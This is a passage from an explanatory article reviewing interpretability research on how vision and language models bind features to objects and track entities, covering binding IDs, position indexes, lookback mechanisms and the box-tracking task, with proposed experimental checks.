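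Tartaglini and Lepori also found that some attention heads, which are attention computations that run side by side in a layer, respond to continuity. They slid one patch of a blob's edge in and out of line with its neighbours, and compared the attention it received with what it received when rotated. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, put far more weight on the patch when it completed the curve. Replacing the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages usually hurt the probe's performance more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. They call this result "somewhat preliminary", and their main comparison uses the layer with the most selective effect in each model. Still, the result begins to explain how an encoder could group the patches of a mug without relying on the label "mug".

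### How a vision-language model looks up an object

Vision-language models pass an encoder's patch vectors to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Early versions often mixed up the features of different objects, for example reporting a blue circle in a picture of a blue square and a red circle. People make similar errors when they have to look quickly. Campbell and colleagues (2024) argued that this difficulty in binding features to objects caused many of the models' failures at counting and visual search. The errors became more common as pictures contained more objects and as those objects shared more features.

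Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked inside one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave it a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, and had it complete the caption. Their analysis suggests that the model does this in three stages. In roughly layers 5 to 15, it matches each shape already in the caption to its position in the picture. Around layers 18 to 21, some attention heads compute the position of the remaining shape. Heads in layers 21 to 27 then use that position to retrieve the shape's colour and form.

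Assouel and colleagues call these internal positions "position IDs". They are independent of content, meaning that the ID for the top-left corner is the same whatever is there. To test this, they used pictures of four shapes in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one of them. For two positions A and B, they averaged the difference between the attention keys over many pictures:

$$D_{A\to B} = \mathbb{E}\left[x_B - x_A\right]$$

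Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the average keys of the patches at the two positions. The shapes and colours vary from picture to picture, so they largely cancel out, leaving the difference in position. The researchers then added $D_{A\to B}$ to the keys at A and subtracted it from the keys at B. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model answered questions about the shape at A with the colour of the shape at B 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions.

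The swap is much stronger evidence of use than the shuffling experiment on DINOv2, because it changed the output to the specific answer the hypothesis predicted. It shows that the model finds an object through an index separate from the object's features, somewhat like the visual indexes Pylyshyn proposed for people. But it wasn't a full test of tracking. The four shapes all differed in colour and form, so the swap didn't test look-alikes. The index also identifies a place, whereas Pylyshyn's index stays with an object as it moves, and only video can test whether a model's index does that.

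The indexes also help explain feature mix-ups. With nine objects that each had their own colour and shape, the model completed the caption correctly 99% of the time, but only 89% when the objects shared a few colours and shapes. With sixteen objects, the figures were 79% and 59%. Position information was weaker when features overlapped. For pictures with shared features, Assouel and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at layer 18 with an average from pictures that had distinct features and the same target position. Accuracy rose to 94% with nine objects and 70% with sixteen, recovering about half of the loss. The other half remains unexplained, as does the reason the indexes weaken, and these results come from one fairly small model.

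### Pointing to one object at a time

Part of the answer may be that similar objects compete for attention. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL searched for a target such as a green T and put most of its attention on distractors that shared the target's colour or shape. People can reduce this interference by attending to objects one at a time. A vision-language model can do something similar if it learns to write down each object's coordinates before answering.

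To test whether pointing helps, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of the model to answer directly and another to point first. They trained both on pictures with up to ten objects and tested them on pictures with 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy dropped to 0% on the larger counts, while the pointing version still counted well. In the search task, both versions were nearly perfect with one target, but only the pointing version did well with several. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut.

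The researchers also looked inside Molmo, a model that already points to objects by writing their coordinates. As it wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention was concentrated on the matching object. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with the attention for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. It appears to keep its place in an ordered sequence. Two identical mugs have different coordinates, so a model that points can count both without confusing them. Some of the record of which objects it has counted is then in the text it writes, and a test of the encoder alone would miss it.

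However, a model must be able to interpret the coordinates it uses. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) showed models 200 photographs and asked them to choose a named object's location from nine options. Qwen3-VL-4B chose correctly 68.5% of the time when the options were phrases such as "top-left", but only 20.0% when the same locations were given as pixel coordinates. Guessing would give 11.1%. When the model instead had to identify the object at a given location, its accuracy was only 3.5 points lower with pixel coordinates than with phrases, and that difference was not statistically significant.

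The format of the options can determine which model scores higher. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B were level when the options were in words, but Qwen2.5-VL led by 39 points with pixel coordinates, and Qwen3-VL led by 54 with coordinates scaled from 0 to 999. Each did best with the coordinate system its developers describe using. Gemini, a much stronger model, scored 94.5% with words and lost 11 points with pixel coordinates, while GPT-4o showed no significant loss. Each photograph contained only one object of the relevant kind, so these results don't measure whether a model can separate two such objects. But they show that a model could locate your mug correctly and still fail a question that uses coordinates.

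### How recent frontier models perform

The best models of mid-2026 made few of the mix-ups that Campbell and colleagues described, at least in simple displays. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The distractors include both red letters and Ts, so a model can't answer from a list of the features present. With 32 letters on the screen, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, which is about chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time.

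Wick also asked the two newer models to count identical black Ts among black Ls. Claude Opus 4.8 got 96.7% of the counts exactly right and GPT-5.5 got 99.3%. No picture had more than four Ts, so these results are weak evidence about larger groups of identical objects. GPT-5.5 used more reasoning tokens (intermediate text that a model generates before answering) when there were more Ts or more letters. Accurate counting may depend on working through the picture, which would fit the findings on pointing.

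Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 51 of 100 trials with a simple display in which every bar was vertical and the question was whether any bar was tilted. It often reported a tilted bar that wasn't there. GPT-5.5 got all 100 right but used far more reasoning tokens than on the reverse task. Wick ran only 25 trials per condition with artificial letters and bars, and the wording of the question changed along with the picture, so the cause is uncertain. The result does show that near-perfect search in one display doesn't guarantee it in another.

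Vision models perform inconsistently on more varied pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question was how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong. To answer, a model has to treat the mugs as separate objects and match the steam to the right ones.

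The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. These figures combine counting with other visual tasks, so we can't tell how many errors came from failing to separate objects.

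In *Humanity's First Exam*, individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the 136 questions from which the researchers built the variants, usually in about a minute. The best models scored higher than that on the full set in a single try. But a model can answer a question about four mugs correctly and then fail on a slight variation. The researchers did not test the same person repeatedly, so the paper does not show how often people do this.

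Misidentifying objects still seems to be a common source of error in harder visual tasks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for intuitive visual reasoning. Problems with perception caused 53% of the failures, and problems with abstract reasoning only 5%. In 20%, the model had misidentified an object, a person or someone's role. These include labelling mistakes, so mistaking one individual for another accounts for at most 20% of the failures.

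### Checks to run

An overall accuracy on "same object" is too easy to earn, so anyone testing an encoder should add three checks:

- **Match the class.** Take the "different objects" pairs from two objects of the same kind, and report the result separately. If half the pairs come from one mug and half from two, a probe that knows only the class will be at 50%.
- **Match the distance.** For every pair from one mug, include a pair from two mugs that is equally far apart, and keep the sizes of the objects similar. In the row of eight patches, the rule based on distance would then drop from 82% to 50%.
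- **Compare with similarity.** Set the best cut-off on the similarity of the two vectors and score it on the same pairs. The probe should beat it clearly.

The most revealing pairs of parts come from exact duplicates, such as two identical mugs. Their handles look the same but belong to different objects, while the handle and base of one mug look different but belong to the same object. An encoder that relies on visual similarity will tend to misclassify both pairs. The tester should check these pairs at every layer, since the distinction can appear in the middle of a network and fade by the end.

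If the encoder passes, the tester can next try an intervention like the one Assouel and colleagues used, but with two identical mugs on different coasters. Swapping the suspected indexes should change the answer to "what colour is the coaster under the left mug?" from one coaster's colour to the other's, while the model still reports two mugs. A closed model doesn't allow this intervention, so the tester can instead ask the same question, move the mugs and coasters around, and repeat the test enough times to see whether the answers stay correct.

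## Finding the tags that tie a language model's facts to the right entity

Language models face a version of the two-mugs problem whenever a text mentions two things of the same kind. One example is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?" A list of what the text mentions isn't enough to answer this, just as the added-up labels weren't enough to tell which fruit was red. Language models answer such questions easily. They can't have learned the answer in training, because Pete and Ann are invented, so the link between Ann and pie must be in the activations.

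A correct answer is only weak evidence of how the model links a person to a food. The two people have different names, so the model might find the word "Ann" and take the nearest food, which is closer to matching labels than to keeping a record of a person. Researchers can use interventions to distinguish these possibilities.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a researcher can do three things to a model that has just read about Pete and Ann:

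1. Run the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Sue loves cake", and put the activations of "cake" in place of those of "pie".
2. Change the position codes so that "jam" and "pie" trade places, and leave the rest of their activations alone.
3. Exchange only the suspected tags on "jam" and "pie", and leave the foods themselves alone.

The answer to "What does Ann love?" should then depend on how the model joins Ann to her food:

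| How the model joins them | "Cake" replaces "pie" | "Jam" and "pie" trade places | "Jam" and "pie" trade tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | A guess | A guess | A guess |
| Ann's own vector already contains "pie" | Pie | Pie | Pie |
| It takes the food that comes second in the text, as Ann does | Cake | Jam | Pie |
| Ann and her food carry matching tags | Cake | Pie | Jam |

### Binding IDs

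Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, ran experiments of all three kinds, mostly on LLaMA-30B, an open model of the time. Their texts said where people live, for example that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model gives each pair an internal tag, or binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both members. In the running example, the activations of Ann and pie would be

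$$Z_{\text{Ann}} = f_E(\text{Ann}) + b_E(2), \qquad Z_{\text{pie}} = f_A(\text{pie}) + b_A(2)$$

The $f$ terms carry the content, and the $b$ terms carry the tag of the second pair. Pete and jam would carry $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$. To answer the question, the model retrieves the food whose tag matches Ann's.

If this is right, replacing one item should not disturb the other pair, a property Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. They replaced the activations of one country with those of a country from another text and held everything else fixed. The model then assigned the new country to the right person, and its answer about the other person stayed the same. When they replaced both a person and a country, the model answered correctly about the new person. When they asked about the person they had removed, it gave the options roughly equal probability.

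They also tested position independence by gradually moving the two people's activations past each other, then doing the same with the countries. A model that relied on position would have switched its answers completely. The model's answers barely changed, apart from a slight preference for whichever country came later.

The third experiment needed the tags themselves. Feng and Steinhardt couldn't extract a tag directly, but they could estimate the difference between two tags:

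$$\Delta_A = b_A(2) - b_A(1) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[Z_{\text{second food}} - Z_{\text{first food}}\right]$$

Averaging over 500 texts cancels out the foods and leaves the difference between the tags. Adding $\Delta_A$ to jam and subtracting it from pie swaps their tags, so the model should answer that Ann loves jam. In Feng and Steinhardt's texts, this edit cut accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was giving the other person's answer almost every time. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97%, as the hypothesis predicts, because each person's tag then matches the original answer again. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

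These results fit only the last row of the table. The tags are also fairly general. With three people in the text, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then inserted tags from other tasks. Tags from texts about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for tags from the original task. Tags from short biographies raised it to only 47%. The same edits worked on every sufficiently large model in two families, and worked better on larger ones. But on one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding and which corresponds to the second row.

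### Order of mention as the content of the tag

Feng and Steinhardt found that tags lie in a continuous space. When they gave two pairs nearly the same tag, accuracy dropped to about 50%, as if the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. They did not determine which property varies across that space. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the property is mainly order of mention.

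Researchers gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, beginning, for example, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected the model's activations for the box named in the question and looked for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers, one direction ordered the boxes by their position in the list, regardless of their names.

Pushing the activation of Box Z along this direction moved the model's answer down the list. In this example, one step changed "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again and skipped the coat, the fourth item, but larger steps reached the string, the watch and the meat. In the running example, a push in the right direction should change the model's answer about Pete from jam to pie.

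To separate order of mention from distance from the start of the text, Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which moves every box to a later token without changing the order. The value along the direction was strongly correlated with order and almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler. Repeating an earlier sentence did not seem to advance the count either, so the tag appears to count distinct entities.

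This fits with position independence because the model sets the tag while it reads, according to what came before. Moving Ann's activations afterwards doesn't change the tag already in them, so she remains "the second person" wherever a researcher puts them.

Another control gives reason to doubt that the tag records facts. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention the same objects and boxes in the same order without saying that any object was in a box. The order values of the objects and boxes still matched, though the correlation was slightly weaker. A text that merely mentioned Pete, jam, Ann and pie would probably produce much the same tags as one about what they love. The tags make it possible to look up a pairing, but something else has to represent that the text asserts it.

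### Looking up the answer in two steps

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model uses order tags to produce a word. They gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of the characters believes a container holds.

The basic operation is called a lookback. The model copies one piece of information, such as "second person", to two places. One copy, the address, sits on an earlier token beside useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits on a later token, where the model will use the payload. The pointer forms an attention query and the address forms a key. The query and key match, so attention brings the payload to the later token.

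Applied to Pete and Ann, the process would be:

1. As the model reads the text, it tags Ann as the second person and pie as the second food.
2. It copies Ann's tag to the token "pie" as an address. The payload beside it is pie's own tag, "second food".
3. When the question mentions Ann, the model copies "second person" to the last token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address and retrieves "second food".
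4. The model uses "second food" as a new pointer, which retrieves the word "pie".

The fourth step leads to an odd prediction. Suppose the researcher also runs the model on "Ann loves ale, Pete loves tea. What does Ann love?" and copies the last token's activations into the original run. If the researcher copies them from late in the network, they should hold the word "ale", and the model should output "ale". A little earlier, they should hold only "first food". The first food in the original text is jam, so the model should output "jam", which is the answer to neither question.

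Prakash and colleagues got this result with their stories. In one, the original answer was "coffee" and the second run's answer was "tea". Copying the last token's activations from the second run into the original after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", the other drink in the original story. A model that only carried the answer forward would not answer "beer", so this is some of the best evidence that the model uses an index separate from content. With other swaps, they found the order tags on the characters and containers at layers 20 to 34, and the addresses and first payloads on the drinks at layers 33 to 38.

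When a story said that Bob could observe Carla, the model appeared to create another tag for that relation and use it to look up what Carla had done. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports an index for the setting in which a fact holds, separate from the tag for the entity. A model might therefore store what is true of Ann separately from what Pete believes about her. But Prakash and colleagues used only stories with two characters and two containers, and only those the model answered questions about correctly, so their results don't show how well order tags work when a story has many people.

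### Three mechanisms in longer lists

Order tags work much less well in the middle of a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to twenty groups of entities and found that models combine three ways of finding the answer. Two pairs offer too few answers to tell the three apart, so the running example needs two more people. The original text becomes "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Joe loves ale, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The second text is "Ann loves ale, Pete loves pie, Joe loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The researcher copies the last token's activations from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer:

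| Mechanism | What the copied activations pick out | New answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The first pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Pie |
| Reflexive | The word "ale", through a direct pointer to it | Ale |

If the copied activations had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions such as "Who loves pie?" A language model of this kind reads only from left to right, so when it processes "Ann" it hasn't yet seen "pie" and can't store "pie" there as an address. It needs another way to point back to Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group and more on the lexical one when the answer came last, as "pie" does.

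"Ale" in the last row could also mean that the activations already contained the answer. To check, the researchers copied a pointer to a food that the original text didn't mention, such as cod. The model did not output "cod" when they did this at the layer just before retrieval, but it did one layer later. The earlier activations therefore held only a pointer, which had no match in the original text, while the later ones held the word itself.

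With twenty groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one it indicated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of each group $i$ as

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

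Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms pick out. The first term is a bell curve, whose width $\sigma$ is greatest in the middle of the list, so it favours a whole neighbourhood. The other two terms each favour exactly one group. (The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with place in the list.)

This formula scored 0.95 for similarity to the actual output of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, where 1 means identical predictions. A formula that used only position to pick exactly one group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers added 10,000 tokens of filler to the smallest model's text, the lexical mechanism weakened, and position became almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

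In ordinary use, all three mechanisms give the same answer, so the model can be right even where its order tags are blurred. But in the middle of a long list, it depends heavily on Ann's name to find her food. This works only if nobody else in the text is called Ann, so success there is weaker evidence that the model keeps a record for each person than success with two pairs.

### Where the tags come from

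Nobody programs these tags; models learn them during training. Li and Webb (2026) report in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that the training data matters more to their emergence than the attention mechanism does. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". Each sequence used new pairings of arbitrary tokens, so a network couldn't memorise which attribute went with which name.

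After training, the researchers swapped the estimated tags and measured the flip rate, which is how often the network then gave the other attribute. The flip rate was at or near 100% with a varied vocabulary but 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. It also fell from 100% to 44% when each token served only as an entity or only as an attribute during training.

The effect was stronger in a companion task, in which the network had to continue a pattern such as "cat dog cat" or "cat dog dog" with new words. When every token always played the same role, the flip rate was close to zero. These networks still scored near the maximum on ordinary test questions, because a token's identity was enough to give the answer. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, while those with larger vocabularies handled the reversal. Some networks with small vocabularies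 eventually developed the abstract mechanism, but only after training far beyond the point at which they first did well.

Networks without attention also reached a flip rate of 100% on both tasks. I'd be cautious about applying this result to language models, because those networks received five tokens in fixed positions and had separate weights for each position. Their "tag" may be little more than a position in the input. Li and Webb say they don't know how such a network implements the mechanism.

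When a model is trained on narrow data, a high score on familiar sentences doesn't establish that it has general tags. A tester can check for them by putting words in unfamiliar roles, for instance by calling the two people Jam and Pie and asking what Pie loves.

### Whether the tag follows a person or marks a place in the text

The tag meets some of the criteria from the human experiments. It groups facts by entity and, like an object file, is independent of content. Swapping tags also changes the model's behaviour as predicted. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the record changes when the facts do.

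The resemblance is weaker in what the tag attaches to. "Second person" describes Ann's place in the order in which a text introduces people, and another text could introduce her first or fifth. This wouldn't matter if the tag stayed with Ann for the rest of the text. A ticket number at a bakery counter depends only on the order of arrival, but it still identifies one customer until they leave.

Some evidence suggests that indexes persist in this way. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied longer texts that gave several facts about each person. If Pete loves jam and hates tea, while Ann loves pie and hates ale, the model must store which person and which relation each item belongs to. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations of the items formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation.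 "Ale" would be in the cell for the second person and the second relation. Shifting the activations along either direction raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell, while similar changes in random directions had little effect.

They then shuffled the order of the facts about the second and third people. The relation index largely kept the number from the relation's first appearance in the text, whereas an index that recorded only place in the sentence would have changed with the new order. This is encouraging, but it concerns relations such as "lives in", and whether the index for a person persists is more important here.

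One entity can also take part in two facts, as when Ann bakes a pie and Pete eats it. The model must then link "pie" to both people. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that open-source models struggle to encode two bindings on one token, but frontier models can do it. The paper suggests that frontier models may store the two links in separate slots on the token or spread them over neighbouring tokens.

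One part of tracking is also easier in text than in vision, where objects can go out of sight. A transformer can attend to the sentence about Ann for as long as that sentence remains in its input, so these experiments don't force it to keep a running record of her.

### One person under two names, and two people under one

An object file keeps tracking an object when its appearance changes, and the equivalent in a text is tracking an entity when the word for it changes. In the simplest case, a model has to link a pronoun such as "she" to a name such as "Ann". Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) examined how small models handle references to both single people and groups in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*. Their prompts included "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where the next word could be "them" or "her".

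Researchers identified three kinds of attention head in Qwen3-1.7B. One links pronouns to earlier mentions, such as "he" to "John". Another attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister" when the two can form a group. A third attends to the people the next word will refer to and directly affects the choice of pronoun. Copying in activations from a version with "her bike" in place of "her sister" made the model less likely to say "them". Like people, the model was also less likely to say "them" after "Mary with Emma" than after "Mary and Emma".

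The circuit helps explain how different words can refer to the same person, but the main swap replaces a person with a bicycle, so the heads might be responding only to the kind of thing mentioned. Swapping two different sisters would better test whether the heads tell individuals apart. Dang and colleagues also note that the circuit may not be specific to reference, and they studied only pairs joined in a single phrase.

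The closest test for proper names is in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), which measured whether mentions of the same real person, place or organisation clustered together in a model's activations, apart from mentions of others. When one name could refer to several entities, five models scored between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. In Llama-2-7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state started out mixed together but were clearly separate by layer 8.

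The models had more trouble when one entity had several names, scoring 0.66 to 0.8. They did worst when the names looked very different. Llama-2-7B, for example, scored 0.5 on the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. Similar spelling evidently helps, as one would expect if the models relied partly on labels. These entities also exist outside the text, so the scores may reflect what a model learned in training about which names go together, as well as any record it makes while reading.

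The 2026 study of grids by Dai and colleagues includes a test that a model can't solve from stored knowledge. A text places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then gives the sex of "the person living in Singapore" and of "the person living in Canada". The researchers could decode from the activations of "female" that it belonged to the CEO, so the model had connected a new description to a person the text had introduced by another. Accuracy was 95% when the facts fitted stereotypes and 94% when they didn't.

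I find this the best evidence so far that the tag can follow an individual, but it has two weaknesses. It comes from decoding, without an intervention. Also, in the printed example, the descriptions come in the same order as the people, so a tag that restarted its count at the third sentence would also match each description to the right person.

A stronger version would give the facts before the descriptions and add an intervention. The prompt could state that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, then that Ann is the baker and Pete the plumber, and end with the question of what the baker loves. If "the baker" shares Ann's tag, replacing that tag with Pete's should change the answer from pie to jam. If the model only goes from "baker" to the word "Ann" and then looks for that word, the replacement should have little effect.

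The opposite case, two people with one name, was a common source of mistakes for earlier models. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, gave models documents about different people who shared a name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often gave ambiguous answers or merged facts about different people. A model that looked up facts by name alone would make these errors, since the name matches every document. But the errors don't prove that the model lacked separate records, because it might have chosen badly between them.

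A cleaner test would use two invented people: "Ann from Leeds loves jam. Ann from York loves pie. Both Anns are at the door, and the one from York rings the bell. What does the Ann who rang love?" Because the women share a name, the model has to connect the ringing to one Ann and then find her food. A tester should vary which woman is described first and which one rings. A tester with access to the activations can also swap the two Anns' tags. The answer should then change from pie to jam, while the model should still report two women called Ann.

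## Testing whether a language model updates its record when things change

The facts in the texts about Pete and Ann stay the same. Ann loves pie throughout, so a model that tags her and the pie correctly never has to revise anything. But people ask assistants to keep track of many things that change. When a file moves to another folder or a meeting moves to another day, the model has to give the current answer while the old one is still in the text.

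### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023) designed a widely used test of whether language models keep track of changes in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. A text gives the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to twelve operations that put objects into a box, remove them, or move them to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains", and only the exact set of objects counts as correct. The boxes' contents are random, so knowing where eggs or books usually go doesn't help.

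This short instance comes from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026):

| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | nothing | peach, watch, apple | clock |

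Boxes 3 to 6 keep what they had. The correct answer for Box 1 is the peach, the watch and the apple.

Each operation affects at most two boxes, so a model that ignores every operation can still score well overall. The same problem undermined an early result. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) reported in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* that a linear probe could read each entity's current state from two language models, BART and T5. In an experiment with beakers of coloured liquid, the probe was right about 75% to 76% of the states. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results and found that 87.6% of the cases were trivial, because the beaker had not changed or an instruction had emptied it. On the other 12.4%, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time.

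Kim and Schuster therefore split their results by how many operations had affected the box in question. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. GPT-3.5, which had been trained on a lot of code, still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven operations. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal later reported in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) that training on code helps.

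### A running record or a reconstruction

A model could get the answer in two ways. It could keep a running record, working out each row of the table as it reads and looking up Box 1 in the last row when the question comes. Or it could reconstruct the answer, waiting until the question mentions Box 1 and then collecting whatever in the sentences is relevant to that box.

Reconstruction doesn't even require the model to take the operations in order. If every object is unique and every operation is possible, counting is enough to determine whether object $o$ is in box $b$:

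$$\text{present}(o,b) = \text{in}(o,b) - \text{out}(o,b)$$

Here "in" is the number of times the text places the object in that box, including the opening description, and "out" is the number of times the text takes it out. An object has to go in before it can come out, so the difference is always 1 or 0. The apple scores $1 - 1 = 0$ for Box 0 and $1 - 0 = 1$ for Box 1. A transformer could in principle use attention to gather all these sentences at once.

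The shortcut works because each operation names the objects involved. It fails on "Move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1", because what moves depends on what Box 0 holds at that point. Kim and Schuster trained a small T5 model on the task, and it was nearly perfect on the standard version. On a version that included this instruction, almost all the model's mistakes were on cases that required interpreting the instruction.

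### What probes find before and after the question

Tang and colleagues looked for a running record in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They read the activations at the last word before the answer, such as "the" in "Box 1 contains the". For each of 100 objects, they trained a "global" probe on these activations to predict which box, if any, held the object. A "local" probe predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the prompt's last phrase.

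In CodeLlama, the global probes scored below 0.3 on objects that the text had mentioned, where guessing would score about 0.12. The local probes scored almost 0.9, where guessing would score 0.5. Another set of probes identified which objects the text had mentioned. So at that point the model has information about what is in Box 1 and which objects were mentioned, but little about what is in each of the other boxes. Llama showed the same pattern.

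The two scores aren't directly comparable, because choosing among eight options is harder than answering yes or no. The local probes also made many errors despite scoring 0.9. They found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they flagged were there.

The model might still keep a running record earlier in the text, so Tang and colleagues also probed the box number at the end of each operation, where the model has read that operation and everything before it. In CodeLlama, these probes found 29% of the objects that were present, and only 13% of the objects they flagged were actually there. For Llama, the figures were 51% and 15%. A box's contents mostly became readable after the question had named that box.

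The model seems to combine the operations in parallel, rather than work through them in order after the question arrives, one group of layers at a time. If it worked in order, early layers at the last word would hold "peach", later ones "peach, watch", and the last ones all three objects. Tang and colleagues trained probes for the earlier states, and their accuracy did not peak in earlier layers than that of the probes for the final state.

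The main weakness of this evidence is that the models often failed the task in the format Tang and colleagues used for probing, which included no worked examples. After one operation on the box, Llama gave the exact contents only 29% of the time, compared with 91% when the prompt included two worked examples. CodeLlama was right 5% of the time, or 13% without the empty boxes. The test of earlier states partly avoids this problem because it used only texts that the models got right. But a model might keep a better record when worked examples make the task clear, so the global probes would be more convincing if someone repeated them with such examples.

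### A removal tag that attaches to the word

The model handles a statement that an object was put into a box much as it handles the opening description. It links the object to the box through order-based tags, the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt proposed. Removal is harder to study because success means that the model doesn't produce a particular word.

Tang and colleagues compared each object's score as an answer with and without a sentence that removed the object from a box. The removal sentence made the object less likely relative to the others, even when it was about a different box from the one in the question. The effect was stronger when the boxes matched, so there may also be a box-specific mechanism, but it seems weak.

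They then trained a probe to tell whether an object had never been in a box, was in it, or had left it. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probe could read this at both the word "jar" and the number "2". When they erased the signal at "jar" in an early layer, the model wrongly included the jar in its answer. Erasing it at "2" had no effect on the answer, even though the probe had been more accurate there. So the model has information about which box the jar left, but its answer depends on a tag that marks the jar as removed from every box.

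The original task can't reveal this flaw because it never has two jars. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which a global tag should cause an error. When a model got a text wrong, they also erased the tag and measured how often this restored the missing object.

| Text and question | Correct answer | Object wrongly missing, 13B / 70B | Object restored, 13B / 70B |
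|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | The hat | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
| One pill is in Box 0, and another is in Box 3 with a jar. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | The jar and the pill | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
| The apple is in Box 0. Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | The apple and the peach | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

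The pill example resembles the one with two mugs. The text mentions two objects of the same kind, something happens to one of them, and the model often acts as if it happened to both. A system that tracked each pill wouldn't make this mistake, but one that attached "removed" to the word "pill" would. The hat text is weaker evidence, because a person might also read "Remove the hat from Box 0" as a slip for Box 3.

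Erasing the tag fixed most of the pill errors, which is good evidence that the tag caused them, though the figures are for whichever single layer worked best. Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama much less with the peach, probably because the model also has to work out that the peach went in after it came out. Llama rarely failed the peach test, so its 50% comes from only a few texts. The larger model made about half as many pill errors.

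Both models are old, and it is unclear how far the result applies to current ones. Anyone can try the pill text on a closed model, since the test needs only the model's answers.

### Redirecting the answer after a swap

Kim and Schuster's task has no swap operation. Oh and Demberg (2026) added one in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the items of Box S and Box R, the model must say what Box R contains. The instruction doesn't name any objects, so the model can't answer by collecting the objects mentioned with Box R.

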